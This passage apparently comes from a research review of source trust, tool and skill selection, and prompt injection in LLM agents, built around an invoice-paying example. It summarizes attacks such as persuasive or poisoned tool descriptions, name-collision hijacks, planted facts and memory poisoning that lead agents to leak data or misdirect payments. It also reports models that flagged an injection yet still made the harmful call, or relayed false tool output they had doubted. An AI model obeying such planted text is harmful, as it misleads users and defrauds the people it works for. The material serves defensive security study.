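Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a simple equation. Let the margin be how much likelier the model finds the proposed answer than the correct one, measured in log-odds. Then:

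margin after the claim = w × margin before the claim + e

The term e is the push from the new evidence, and w is the weight the model gives its own earlier view. A reasoner following Bayes' rule would have w = 1, and its trust in the source would affect only e. In the nine models, w ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the claim came from a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. For Google's small Gemma-4-E4B, w was 0.60 for users and 0.00 for tools, so once it had a tool result, how strongly it had favoured one answer over the other no longer mattered.

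Being able to check an answer did little to stop models from adopting a wrong one. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as evidence. A model may therefore correctly reject a claim when a reviewer asks about it, but still act on that claim when it appears as evidence.

Tools that look things up can also mislead a model about facts it already knows. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the output of three tools and gave it to 14 models. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for a sub-agent that summarized documents, and 35.5% for a program that ran calculations. On questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. For instance, all 14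 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted plausible false search results about half the time. In some reasoning traces, the model questioned the result and mentioned the correct value, then gave the user the false one without a warning.

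Yang and colleagues also moved the same false content from the tool result to the user's message, or placed it under a heading for background material. For the sub-agent, this made little difference to adoption. For search, the only notable change was that adoption rose when the content was under the heading. For the calculating program, adoption was much higher when the content came as a tool result.

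The three studies can be reconciled. Models favor tools most clearly when the answer has to be computed, as in Kawada and Kellis's problems and with the calculating program. They favor tools weakly or not at all for facts that somebody looks up or reports, as in Bronder's last study. It is sensible to trust a calculator over a person's arithmetic. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible reading.

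### Preferences among publishers, shops and institutions

A source also has an identity, such as a newspaper or a ministry. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented the sources and the facts so that what the models had learned about real ones couldn't affect the result. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, building or event, and measured how attributing the tables to sources changed the probability of each answer.

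Overall, the models preferred government sources, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. The models also preferred a claim with any source to one with none, and favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, most models rarely chose it, even though the tables gave them no way to settle the conflict.

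Real source names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between items with the same meaning but different source labels. Many preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose a paper labeled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision.

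Models behaved less sensibly with news. For each of 3,855 events, the researchers asked a model to choose one of three articles, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices shifted too, and models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by forging the name of a respected source, because models responded similarly to names and web addresses that looked alike.

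Those experiments gave the model a few prepared items. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues let 12 agent models run their own web searches for 4,822 requests covering products, accommodation and academic papers. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

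An agent's preference for some sites over others can leave the user with a worse item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose just one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). It chose the worse item 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the disfavoured site.

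Song and colleagues had used the same searches to determine which sites each model preferred, so this gap could partly reflect other differences between the sites' listings. A second experiment removes most of that doubt by keeping each item's title and text and changing only the site it appeared to come from. The same item did better under a preferred site's name for every model in every domain. The advantage ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points and was generally largest in shopping.

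They also showed how such a preference could arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products and attached made-up shop names to the products. If one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. When the share was 50%, they showed no preference. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for quality, although only quality determined the right answers in training.

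### Repetition and missing facts

An official source does not always win. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media claims in three arrangements:

- two identical tables from two different social media accounts
- one table with both accounts named in its heading
- the same table twice, from a single account.

The number of times a claim appeared affected the models far more than the number of independent sources behind it. When the social media claim appeared in two separate tables, all the models switched to it, whether the tables came from two accounts (an average shift of 33.9 percentage points) or from one account repeated (30.0 points). When both accounts were named above a single table, the models stayed with the government's claim, even though two sources still disagreed with it, and the average shift was 6.2 points.

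This makes duplicates dangerous for the invoice agent. Suppose someone has saved the forged letter about Northfield's bank details twice in the supplier folder. In the earlier example of similarity search, the letter outscored the genuine contract clause and the program returned only two passages, so two copies of the letter would take both places. The agent would read the false account number twice and never see the contract.

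Models also rely more on their preconceptions when evidence is missing. Song and colleagues noticed that when a request specified a price but the product page didn't list one, agents justified choosing a preferred shop by saying its prices were usually low. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points.

### Which remedies worked

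Telling a model to ignore its preferences had little effect. Khan and colleagues found that an instruction not to be biased towards any news source barely changed the model's choices and sometimes increased the bias. Song and colleagues told agents that a shop's web address had no relation to a product's price, but the agents' preference stayed almost the same.

More specific instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompts to verify the tool's output made models less likely to adopt false content from all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the output was correct. Song and colleagues reduced their agents' preference by 7.4 to 22.5 percentage points by telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap. This method is hard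 to recommend because the operator must know which shop the model disfavours and make a claim about it that may be false.

The authority policy in Liao and colleagues' audit also helped on average, reducing errors from 14.9% to 9.5% of the cases with an untrusted rival claim. Most of the gain came from one Mistral model, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. The policy also reduced errors when the rival claim was marked trusted, and changing the marker altered the models' actions about as often with the policy as without it. The policy seems to have made the models more accurate in general, but not much better at telling permitted sources from others.

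Labels on the content itself have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that a plain "Low" reliability label on search results reduced adoption in every model they tested. In Bronder's first study, marking the record "unchecked" did not reduce the use of false codes, and the model used correct codes in only 3 of 12 cases, down from 11 of 12. Bronder added the mark along with nine other fields, so a short, prominent label may still be worth having.

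Training can change the preferences more directly. Song and colleagues tested three models that chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of equal comparisons. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models chose it in 50% to 52%. To reduce the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small Gemma model to give the same answer to repeated text as the original model gave without the repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, but real documents often repeat a claim in different words, and sometimes the repetition is genuine corroboration.

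### Authority and reliability in the results

Only Liao and colleagues' audit directly addresses authority, because it specifies which source may determine which decision. The others concern reliability. Bronder uses the word "authority" in his title, but he measured whether the model used a claim, and his task included no conflicting instructions. A model that accepts a ministry's claim over a social media account's, or a calculator's answer over a person's, does not violate OpenAI's chain of command.

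The audit doesn't fully separate permission from credibility, though, because a marker that describes a source as untrusted and external suggests both that the source has no permission and that its claims may be false. Halving a claim's influence would be reasonable if the only concern were that it might be false, but a claim from a source without permission to influence the decision should have no effect on it. The models appear to treat permission as a matter of degree, much as they treat credibility.

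The two also conflict on tool results. Under both companies' rules, a tool result has no authority and the user has some, yet in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic problems, models gave the tool's number more weight than the user's. That is reasonable for an invoice total. But if models do the same with account numbers, a letter in the supplier folder could outweigh the clerk, who has the authority to order the payment but may be less convincing about where to send it. None of these experiments tested that case, so the furniture maker has little reason to assume that a model that weighs evidence well will also respect the limits on who may change an account.

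## How does an agent choose a tool or skill, and what sways the choice?

Choosing a tool or skill takes up to four steps. Someone installs the candidates, a search may narrow a long list to a few, and the model picks one based on its name and description. If it picks a skill, the host then loads the full instructions. The author of the tool or skill writes most of the text that determines the choice, and installation is usually the only step where anyone checks who that author is.

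### Which tools and skills become candidates

The furniture maker's agent can choose only from what its host offers: the company's payment tool, the mail firm's tools and the invoice skill. Other agents have more to choose from, such as a public marketplace of skills, and some websites now add tools while the agent is visiting.

MCP requires few checks when an operator connects a server. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, points out that it has no mandatory cryptographic proof of a server's identity or contents. Trust depends on the server's web address or its location on the local machine. The furniture maker's engineers therefore know which address they connected to, but the firm's name, the purpose of its tools and any statement that they are "official" are unverified claims. The protocol also doesn't validate the tools' descriptions, including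 those for each parameter in the input schema.

A registry listing is weak evidence that anyone has vetted a skill, even though a registry can add its own checks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports confirmed malicious skills in all seven registries it covers, including those that claim to have security mechanisms.

### How a search shortens the list

A host with a handful of tools can put all their manifests in the context. Longer lists take up more space and lead to more mistakes. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) found that, with no attacker present, a model chose the correct tool 81.7% of the time from a list of 10 but only 62.5% from a list of 40.

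One solution is to search the descriptions by similarity, as agents do with documents, and keep only the best matches. Developers often call a program that does this for skills a router.

Suppose the furniture maker has three invoice tools and a router that keeps two of them. Each vector has three numbers, which stand loosely for checking, reading and storing. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such plain meanings.) The tool that matches an invoice to a purchase order has the vector (1, 0, 0), the one that reads the total from a PDF has (0, 1, 0), and the one that files paid invoices in an archive has (0, 0.28, 0.96).

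The clerk asks the agent to check Northfield's invoice against the order, a request with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The router shortlists the matching and reading tools. The filing tool's author then rewrites its description to mention checking and reading as well as storing, which changes the tool's vector to (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The table shows the scores for this request and for a second one, (0.6, 0.8, 0), that is more about reading.

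| Tool | Score for the checking request | Score for the reading request |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tool | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reading tool | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Filing tool, original description | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Filing tool, broader description | 0.77 | 0.74 |

With the broader description, the filing tool ranks second for both requests, pushing the reading tool off the shortlist for one and the matching tool off it for the other. Its code hasn't changed, and it still can't check an invoice. Its author didn't need to outrank the specialist tool for either request, because second place was enough to put the filing tool in front of the model. The score doesn't depend on who published the tool. Some tools really do all three jobs, so the router can't treat a broad description as a sign of dishonesty.

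*Surviving the Router* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of poisoned skills for assuming that the agent would always run the skill. In a marketplace, the router must first choose it over harmless ones, and attacks that ignored this step rarely got through. Optimizing skills for both retrieval and their effect on the agent substantially increased the rates of both. The optimized skills also transferred better to other models and routers than skills written without the router in mind.

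Routers can also choose the wrong skill when none is malicious, because agent frameworks typically show them only each skill's name and description. According to *SkillRouter* (2026), this leaves out information that would distinguish similar skills. A router that read the full text chose best, and adding a summary of that text to the description gave only part of the improvement. These results concern accuracy, not resistance to attack. A skill's author controls both the full text and the description, so reading both gives the router more detail but no independent source.

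### How the model chooses between descriptions

The model usually can't see the code of the shortlisted tools, so it has to rely on their descriptions, which may be written by people who want their own tool chosen. A description can also contain instructions to the agent, but promotional wording alone is often enough to change the choice.

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating attacks on MCP agents, tested malicious tools against four ordinary ones, with 10 runs of each case. When the description presented the ordinary tool as outdated, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs. When the description presented the malicious tool as the best option, the attack succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs, although the paper's text gives these rates as above 70%.

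These numbers are rough: eight successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the difference between the two kinds of description could be chance. Guo and colleagues also don't name the model behind these results or report a control with two plainly described tools. If an agent would pick each of two equivalent tools half the time anyway, a 50% success rate may mean the description had no effect.

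Dai and colleagues provide better comparisons. They listed a malicious tool alongside the harmless tool it imitated and tools for other jobs. A small language model repeatedly rewrote the malicious tool's description, using feedback on which tool a stand-in agent chose and how natural the text was. The researchers then tested the final description on requests they had not used during the rewriting. They changed only descriptions and built no harmful tools.

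With 10 tools to choose from, Llama-3.3-70B chose the malicious tool, whose description had been optimized, in 88.65% of cases on one benchmark and 87.94% on another. With 20 tools, the rate was 80.14% on both. A simpler attack copied the harmless tool's description and put an "important" tag around it. With 10 tools, Llama chose that copy in 48.22% and 44.60% of cases, close to an even split between two near-identical tools. The optimized wording therefore seems to account for much of the first attack's success.

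The optimized descriptions also worked on models not used in the optimization. GPT-5 chose the malicious tool in 92.13% of cases on the first benchmark, and the average across four such models and both benchmarks was 81.91%. Adding more harmless tools that could do the job helped only a little. With three harmless tools available, the malicious one still got 75.88% of the choices, compared with 25% under an even split.

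The attack in *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first attracts an agent to a malicious tool, then manipulates the agent through the tool's output. For the first stage, a language model wrote tool names and descriptions using five persuasion strategies, and the researchers kept those an agent responded to. Descriptions that presented the tool as covering the whole task made up 31.6% of the final selections, the largest share of any strategy. This share doesn't show how well the strategy works by itself, but it fits the invoice example, in which breadth got a tool onto the shortlist.

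On a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks, GLM-4.6, the model the researchers had optimized against, called the malicious tool in an average of 93.6% of tasks across four attack scenarios. Descriptions written in one attempt, without refinement, averaged about 39%. The refined tools averaged 63.6% on four other models, transferring less well than Dai and colleagues' descriptions.

The A2M rate counts any task in which the agent called the malicious tool at least once, even if it also used the right tool. In the scenario that measured wasted computing costs, the malicious tool replaced a harmless one instead of competing with it. The 93.6% is therefore not comparable with the rates in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, which count how often an agent chose one tool over another. An agent can also call a malicious tool without following its instructions. GPT-5 called the malicious tools in 65% to 76% of tasks,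 depending on the scenario, but never completed the attacker's goal in two of the three scenarios that measured completion.

### Which parts of a manifest matter

A malicious tool can pose as an extra step in the job instead of replacing a legitimate tool. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this on WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent. They assumed that an attacker controlled a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and used it to add a tool. An attack succeeded if the agent called that tool and sent it data from the task.

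In the main test, the description presented the tool as a required part of the workflow. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5-flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents still completed 81% of the original tasks, so users would often see nothing wrong.

Lee and colleagues then changed the manifest's description, input schema and read-only hint one at a time. The read-only hint is an optional label that a tool's author uses to declare that the tool changes nothing. The table shows the share of runs in which each attack succeeded.

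| What the attacker used | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name and text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Read-only hint | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the input schema | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Description and hint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and schema text | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The alarming result for the read-only hint is probably unreliable. Every tool except the neutral one had a name suggesting a company audit, so the name may explain part of the hint's apparent effect. When the researchers tested the hint with another tool across all four of their tasks, the average success rate was only 6%. Every figure in the table is also a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few runs per cell.

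The evidence for the description is stronger because it also worked in the main test, though its effect varied by model. For example, adding text to the input schema reduced Claude's rate from 100% to 0%. A very long description padded with compliance language never worked on Claude in 40 runs but worked on Gemini 72% of the time. An operator can't assume that a description one model ignores will be harmless to another.

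The name alone may matter too. A tool with a plausible business name succeeded in 39% of runs. However, the paper describes this condition inconsistently, once with a warning in the tool's description and once with the description unmanipulated, so the name alone may not explain the result.

### What is known about choosing skills

There is less evidence on skills. The clearest experiment is in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), which gave agents a choice between an original skill and a copy that differed only in its description. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of 100 skills in four ways and tried five requests for each skill, for 2,000 trials per model. On average, the agents chose the rewritten version 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Every model preferred the rewritten versions, and two chose them more than 80% of the time.

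This test isolates the effect of the description well, but a rewritten skill is easier to pick from a pair than in real use. A real agent may have several relevant skills or none, and the router may remove the rewritten skill before the model sees it. The preference is harmless when the two skills do the same thing, but it becomes dangerous when an attacker copies a useful skill, changes its instructions and gives the copy a more attractive description.

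The user's wording can also affect the choice. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) considers an attacker who influences both a skill's description and the user's prompt. Together, the two texts make one of several similar skills look like the best match, without an explicit instruction to use it. This could happen to the furniture maker if the clerk copied a suggested request from the skill author's website.

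Once the model has chosen a skill, the host loads the full SKILL.md file. The agent can then compare the instructions with the description that led it to choose the skill, which it can't do with a tool. But the same author wrote both texts, and loading the file doesn't confirm who that author is. The framework in the *Under the Hood* experiment could load a skill's contents as well as its description, and the rewritten descriptions still had their effect.

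### What happens when two tools have the same name

A name collision can decide which tool an agent uses before the model makes any choice. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the malicious script registered a tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one was registered. The system kept the first registration, so the agent saw only the malicious version, and a more careful model would not have helped. The attack succeeded in every run with all three models.

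In a separate timing test, replacing an already registered tool worked every time if the attacker did it before the agent started, and never if the attacker did it after the agent had fetched its list of tools. Users had a better chance of noticing these replacement attacks than the ones that relied on descriptions, because agents completed the original task in fewer than 20% of runs.

Other systems handle duplicate names differently from WebMCP. The MCP draft recommends prefixes, which keep both tools visible but leave the model to choose between them. With skills, a project's copy usually replaces the user's own. All these rules determine which text the agent sees, but none establishes which publisher has the better claim to the name.

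### Are install counts a good sign?

People who browse a registry can use install counts to choose between similar skills. A high count is some evidence that a skill works, since many users would probably drop one that didn't. It is weaker evidence of safety, because people can install a skill without inspecting it. A skill that does its job but secretly copies users' invoices elsewhere could keep its users. Someone might also inflate the count with repeated downloads, unless the registry filters them out. Installs of an old version also don't show that the latest update works or is safe.

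The model often doesn't see a tool's install count, which isn't part of a basic tool manifest, so popularity mainly affects which tools people install and how a registry ranks them. A tool's author can still claim in the description that it is popular. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour accounts with more followers, which suggests that such a claim could work, but their experiments concerned conflicting facts, not tools. Dai and colleagues and the A2M researchers did not test install counts, so their results don't show how much a real or invented count would add to a persuasive description.

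### Which remedies help at this step

**Verified publishers.** Checking who registered a tool can prevent impersonation. Lee and colleagues tied each tool to its origin and rejected any tool with the same name from a different origin. This lowered the success rates of their two name-based attacks from 94% and 100% to 0%. They simulated the check in their own test client. A real system would also need a reliable record of which origin owns each name, or it might protect whoever registered the name first, even an impersonator.

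However, a publisher can prove its identity and still exaggerate what its tool does. It is also better for the host to check the publisher than to rely on the model to notice a forged name, since Khan and colleagues found that models responded similarly to lookalike names. Shen and colleagues recommend signed manifests and mutual authentication but did not test them.

An operator can restrict the agent to a fixed allowlist of approved tools. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't work if nobody installs the malicious tool. They argue that attackers can bypass or spoof allowlists, as they do with software packages, but they didn't test an allowlist, so the case for using one rests on its logic. Its protection depends on how well the tools are reviewed. The list should also fix the approved version of each tool, because a server can change its descriptions later.

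Models also make fewer mistakes with a shorter list of tools. But a shorter list offers no protection once a malicious tool is on it. Dai and colleagues' attack succeeded slightly more often with five tools than with 10, probably because there were fewer distractions from the malicious one.

The operator could rewrite every tool description in plain, neutral language before the model sees it. In the A2M study, Li and colleagues tested automatic paraphrasing, which reduced calls to malicious tools only from 80.7% to 72.5% on average. The rate fell from 62.2% to 38.4% with Kimi-K2, did not change with GPT-5, and rose with Qwen3-Max. A paraphrase may remove the sales language but keep the false claim. Descriptions based on what the code does would be a better test of the idea, but the study covered only paraphrasing.

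Some MCP clients show the user a tool's description and ask for permission before calling the tool. This helps against crude attacks. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to rank descriptions by how suspicious they looked, and two kinds with overt tags or commands stood out from the harmless originals. The optimized descriptions had an average rank of 4.00, almost the same as the originals' 4.03, on a scale where 6 was least suspicious. The study was too small to prove that people can't tell optimized descriptions from harmless ones, but it gives little reason to rely on users reading the description.

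**Selection on tested behaviour.** The furniture maker could instead run each candidate on old invoices with known answers and choose the one that makes the fewest errors. This would expose the filing tool in the earlier example, which claims to check invoices but can't. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this remedy, so their results don't show how well it would work against an attacker. A malicious tool could return the right answers while also sending the invoices to someone else, and it would pass because the agent would see only the answers. The company would therefore also have to monitor the tool's network traffic and file changes during the test, and repeat the test after every update.

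## What happens when a skill, tool or document carries hostile instructions?

An agent that follows a sentence in an e-mail can use the access it already has to send money or open a file. The furniture maker has given the agent a payment tool, mail tools and the supplier folder, so an attacker who gets text into the context can try to use all of these without breaking into any of them.

Hostile text can arrive in retrieved documents and tool results, in tool manifests, or in skills. The table compares these channels.

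| | Documents and tool results | Tool manifests | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the text enters the context | During the task, after a search or a tool call | When the host loads the list of tools, usually before the user's request | The description at startup, the full instructions once the model selects the skill |
| How much authority models tend to give it | Very little in some models, a lot in others | Often more than the facts about how to call the tool would need | A lot, since the user installed the skill to guide the agent |
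| Privileges at hand | All the agent's tools | All the agent's tools, plus a tool of the attacker's own | All the agent's tools, plus any script in the skill's folder |
| How long the effect lasts | One session, unless the agent saves the text or finds the document again | Every session while the server stays connected | Every matching task while the skill stays installed |

Hostile instructions have much the same privileges whether they arrive through a skill, a tool or a document, because the host usually runs a permitted tool call without information about which text prompted it. These channels differ more in how the model treats the text and how long the text continues to affect the agent.

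### Instructions in documents and tool results

Suppose the e-mail with Northfield's invoice includes a line asking any AI system that reads it for copies of the supplier contracts. The clerk asked only for a payment, but the agent opens the e-mail to find the amount, and the line enters the context as part of a tool result. If the model follows it, the agent searches the folder for the contracts and e-mails them. Both steps are ordinary calls to approved tools, so an observer would see nothing wrong.

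Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, measured how often attacks like this succeed. They gave 10 models 65 everyday tasks, such as finding national parks or searching for papers, and made 405 malicious tools by altering harmless ones. The benchmark has 2,000 test cases. The tools actually ran, and the researchers judged each attack by checking the workspace afterwards, for example to see whether the agent had changed a sensitive file. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

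Some malicious tools returned a message that appeared to come from the user and announced a more urgent job. Others returned a fake error with instructions for fixing it. In another attack, a legitimate tool retrieved a document that contained the hostile instruction. The table compares these attacks with one that places an instruction in a tool's description.

| Model | Tool description | Result posing as the user | Fake error | Poisoned document |
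|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| Average of all 10 models | 20.2% | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that posed as the user, but it followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists hostile instructions in one channel will resist them in another. The tool-result attack worked on GPT-4o mini even though OpenAI had trained it to rank tool results below the user's instructions, perhaps because the text claimed to come from the user.

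The figures for poisoned documents are the least precise. They are all multiples of 5%, which suggests few test cases per model, and five of the 10 models never followed the instruction.

Hostile text can also corrupt what a model writes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that draft compliance documents. The average success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o and more than 83% for each of three small open-weight models. Attacks meant to make Sonnet 5 override its instructions, break the document's format, leak data or suppress content succeeded in 0% to 5% of cases, so some other kind of attack must have succeeded much more often to bring its average up to 10.7%.

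### False facts planted to change a decision

The forged letter about Northfield's bank details misleads the agent without instructing it to do anything, and other forged documents could do the same. A forged price list could make an inflated invoice look correct, and a forged delivery note could convince the agent that missing timber had arrived.

A planted fact gives the attacker less freedom than an injected instruction, because it can change only a decision the agent already has to make, such as whether an invoice is correct or which account to pay. An injected instruction, like the line asking for the supplier contracts, can start a new task. But if the attacker wants money and the agent pays invoices, changing a decision in the existing task is probably enough.

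Planted facts are also harder to deal with. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, or to find instructions where only data should be. The forged letter is data, so these defences wouldn't catch it. A benchmark that counts forbidden tool calls would also miss the attack, because the clerk had authorized a payment to Northfield.

The evidence on how often planted facts mislead models comes mostly from question answering. The models Yang and colleagues tested often repeated false search results, but they only had to give an answer. An agent about to make a payment might be more careful, or might have a rule that requires a phone call first. None of these experiments measured how often an agent with such a rule would still pay.

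An attacker can combine the two methods. Zhang and colleagues' fake error, for example, is a false claim that a tool has failed, followed by an instruction that would make sense if it had. A model that checks only whether the instruction is reasonable may miss that the tool has not failed.

### How memory carries the effect into later sessions

An injected instruction normally loses its effect when the session ends and the host clears the context. Many agents also have a memory, a file or database in which they save notes for later. The forged letter could then affect a payment long after anyone last opened it:

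1. On Monday the agent reads the letter while answering a question about Northfield.
2. It saves a note that Northfield's bank details have changed, with the new account number.
3. On Friday another clerk asks it to pay Northfield, and the host loads the note into the new context.
4. The agent pays the account in the note without searching the folder.

The agent wrote the note in its own words, so nothing shows that it came from the letter unless the host records the source. If someone discovers the forgery on Wednesday and deletes the letter, the note will still be there.

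An agent's memory can store instructions as well as facts. If an agent saves "send a copy of every invoice to the archive address", the note becomes a standing instruction. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), in discussing how to test skills, points out that memory and skills both carry procedures into a fresh context. A poisoned note therefore works much like a skill, though nobody chose to install it.

For the attack to succeed, the agent must first save the text and later act on it. Let s be the probability that the agent saves it, and a the probability that it acts on the note in any one later session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n sessions is:

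s × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

With invented values of s = 0.2 and a = 0.3, the chance is 6% over one later session and about 19% over 10. A test that stops after one session would miss most of that risk.

There are fewer measurements of attacks through memory than through the other routes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that memory poisoning succeeded in 118 of 1,025 tests (11.5%), compared with 27.2% for ordinary tool poisoning. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't show that memory is safer. Researchers have since built *MemHarmBench* (2026), a dedicated benchmark for injection across sessions.

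### Manifests of tools that the agent never calls

In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in a tool's description could make Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, leak a user's data. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the description went straight into the model's context without the client checking it.

A poisoned tool can cause harm without ever being called. Suppose the furniture maker connects a currency converter whose description includes a made-up company rule that the agent must e-mail a record of each supplier payment to an outside auditor. Northfield invoices in pounds, so the agent never uses the converter. But the description has been in the agent's context since the first turn, so after paying Northfield, the agent sends the e-mail with the mail firm's legitimate tool. The log contains a normal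 payment and e-mail, but no call to the converter. Anyone investigating the leak would probably look at the mail firm first.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit tool poisoning. In each test, the user's request fits one tool on a trusted server, but the attacker wants the agent to call a more powerful tool on the same server. In the main example, a user asks to read a file, and the agent overwrites a security key. Part of the poisoned description resembles the description of the tool the user needs, and the rest redirects the agent. One language model wrote and revised the redirecting part, while others gave feedback on each attempt.

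The tests used 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers. The success rate was the share of valid responses in which the agent called the powerful tool. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the automated descriptions had a success rate of 84.2%, compared with 48.2% for the benchmark's handwritten ones. The gain was much smaller on some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, where the rate rose from 66.0% to 66.7%.

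Letting a model reason before it acted made the attack more effective, raising its success rate from 7.4% to 40.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-32B. Perhaps the extra steps helped the model work out how the false rule applied to the request. Li and colleagues had also tuned the descriptions on Qwen3-32B, so its figure may be unusually high. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of current rates.

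A malicious tool can also collect data through its parameters, if the agent does call it. The converter's input schema might include a field for the supplier's bank details, which the converter doesn't need. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks of this type had the highest average success rate, 76.5%. But the field in their example was for the name of the language model, which many agents would have no reason to keep secret, so the figure doesn't show that an agent would hand over a contract as readily.

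### The 2026 comparison of agent frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested whether the software around a model offers any protection. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects the model to its tools. In July 2026, the researchers combined 11 frameworks and one direct connection to OpenAI's interface with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, most of them in tool descriptions. Each agent had access to a harmless server, a malicious server and a workspace containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded any data that reached the attacker.

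The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a result, or 22.9%. The researchers divided these successes by the strength of the evidence:

- In 64.9%, the agent made a call that served the attack, such as reading a planted file or naming the attacker's address, but nothing reached the attacker's web server.
- In 23.0%, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret.
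- In 12.1%, the secret arrived.

Only a small share had a confirmed leak, but the other attacks were not necessarily harmless. In about half of all successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in that call.

The choice of model made a large difference.

| Model | Attack success rate |
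|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models did much better than the older ones, whereas Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are easier to attack. In their benchmark, the agent had to use tools to carry out the attack, so a weak model could pass because it was unable to complete the attacker's task. A stronger model may be better at completing the attack, but it can also be better at recognizing it.

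In four of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. An operator who searches the model's messages for warnings could wrongly conclude that it had resisted.

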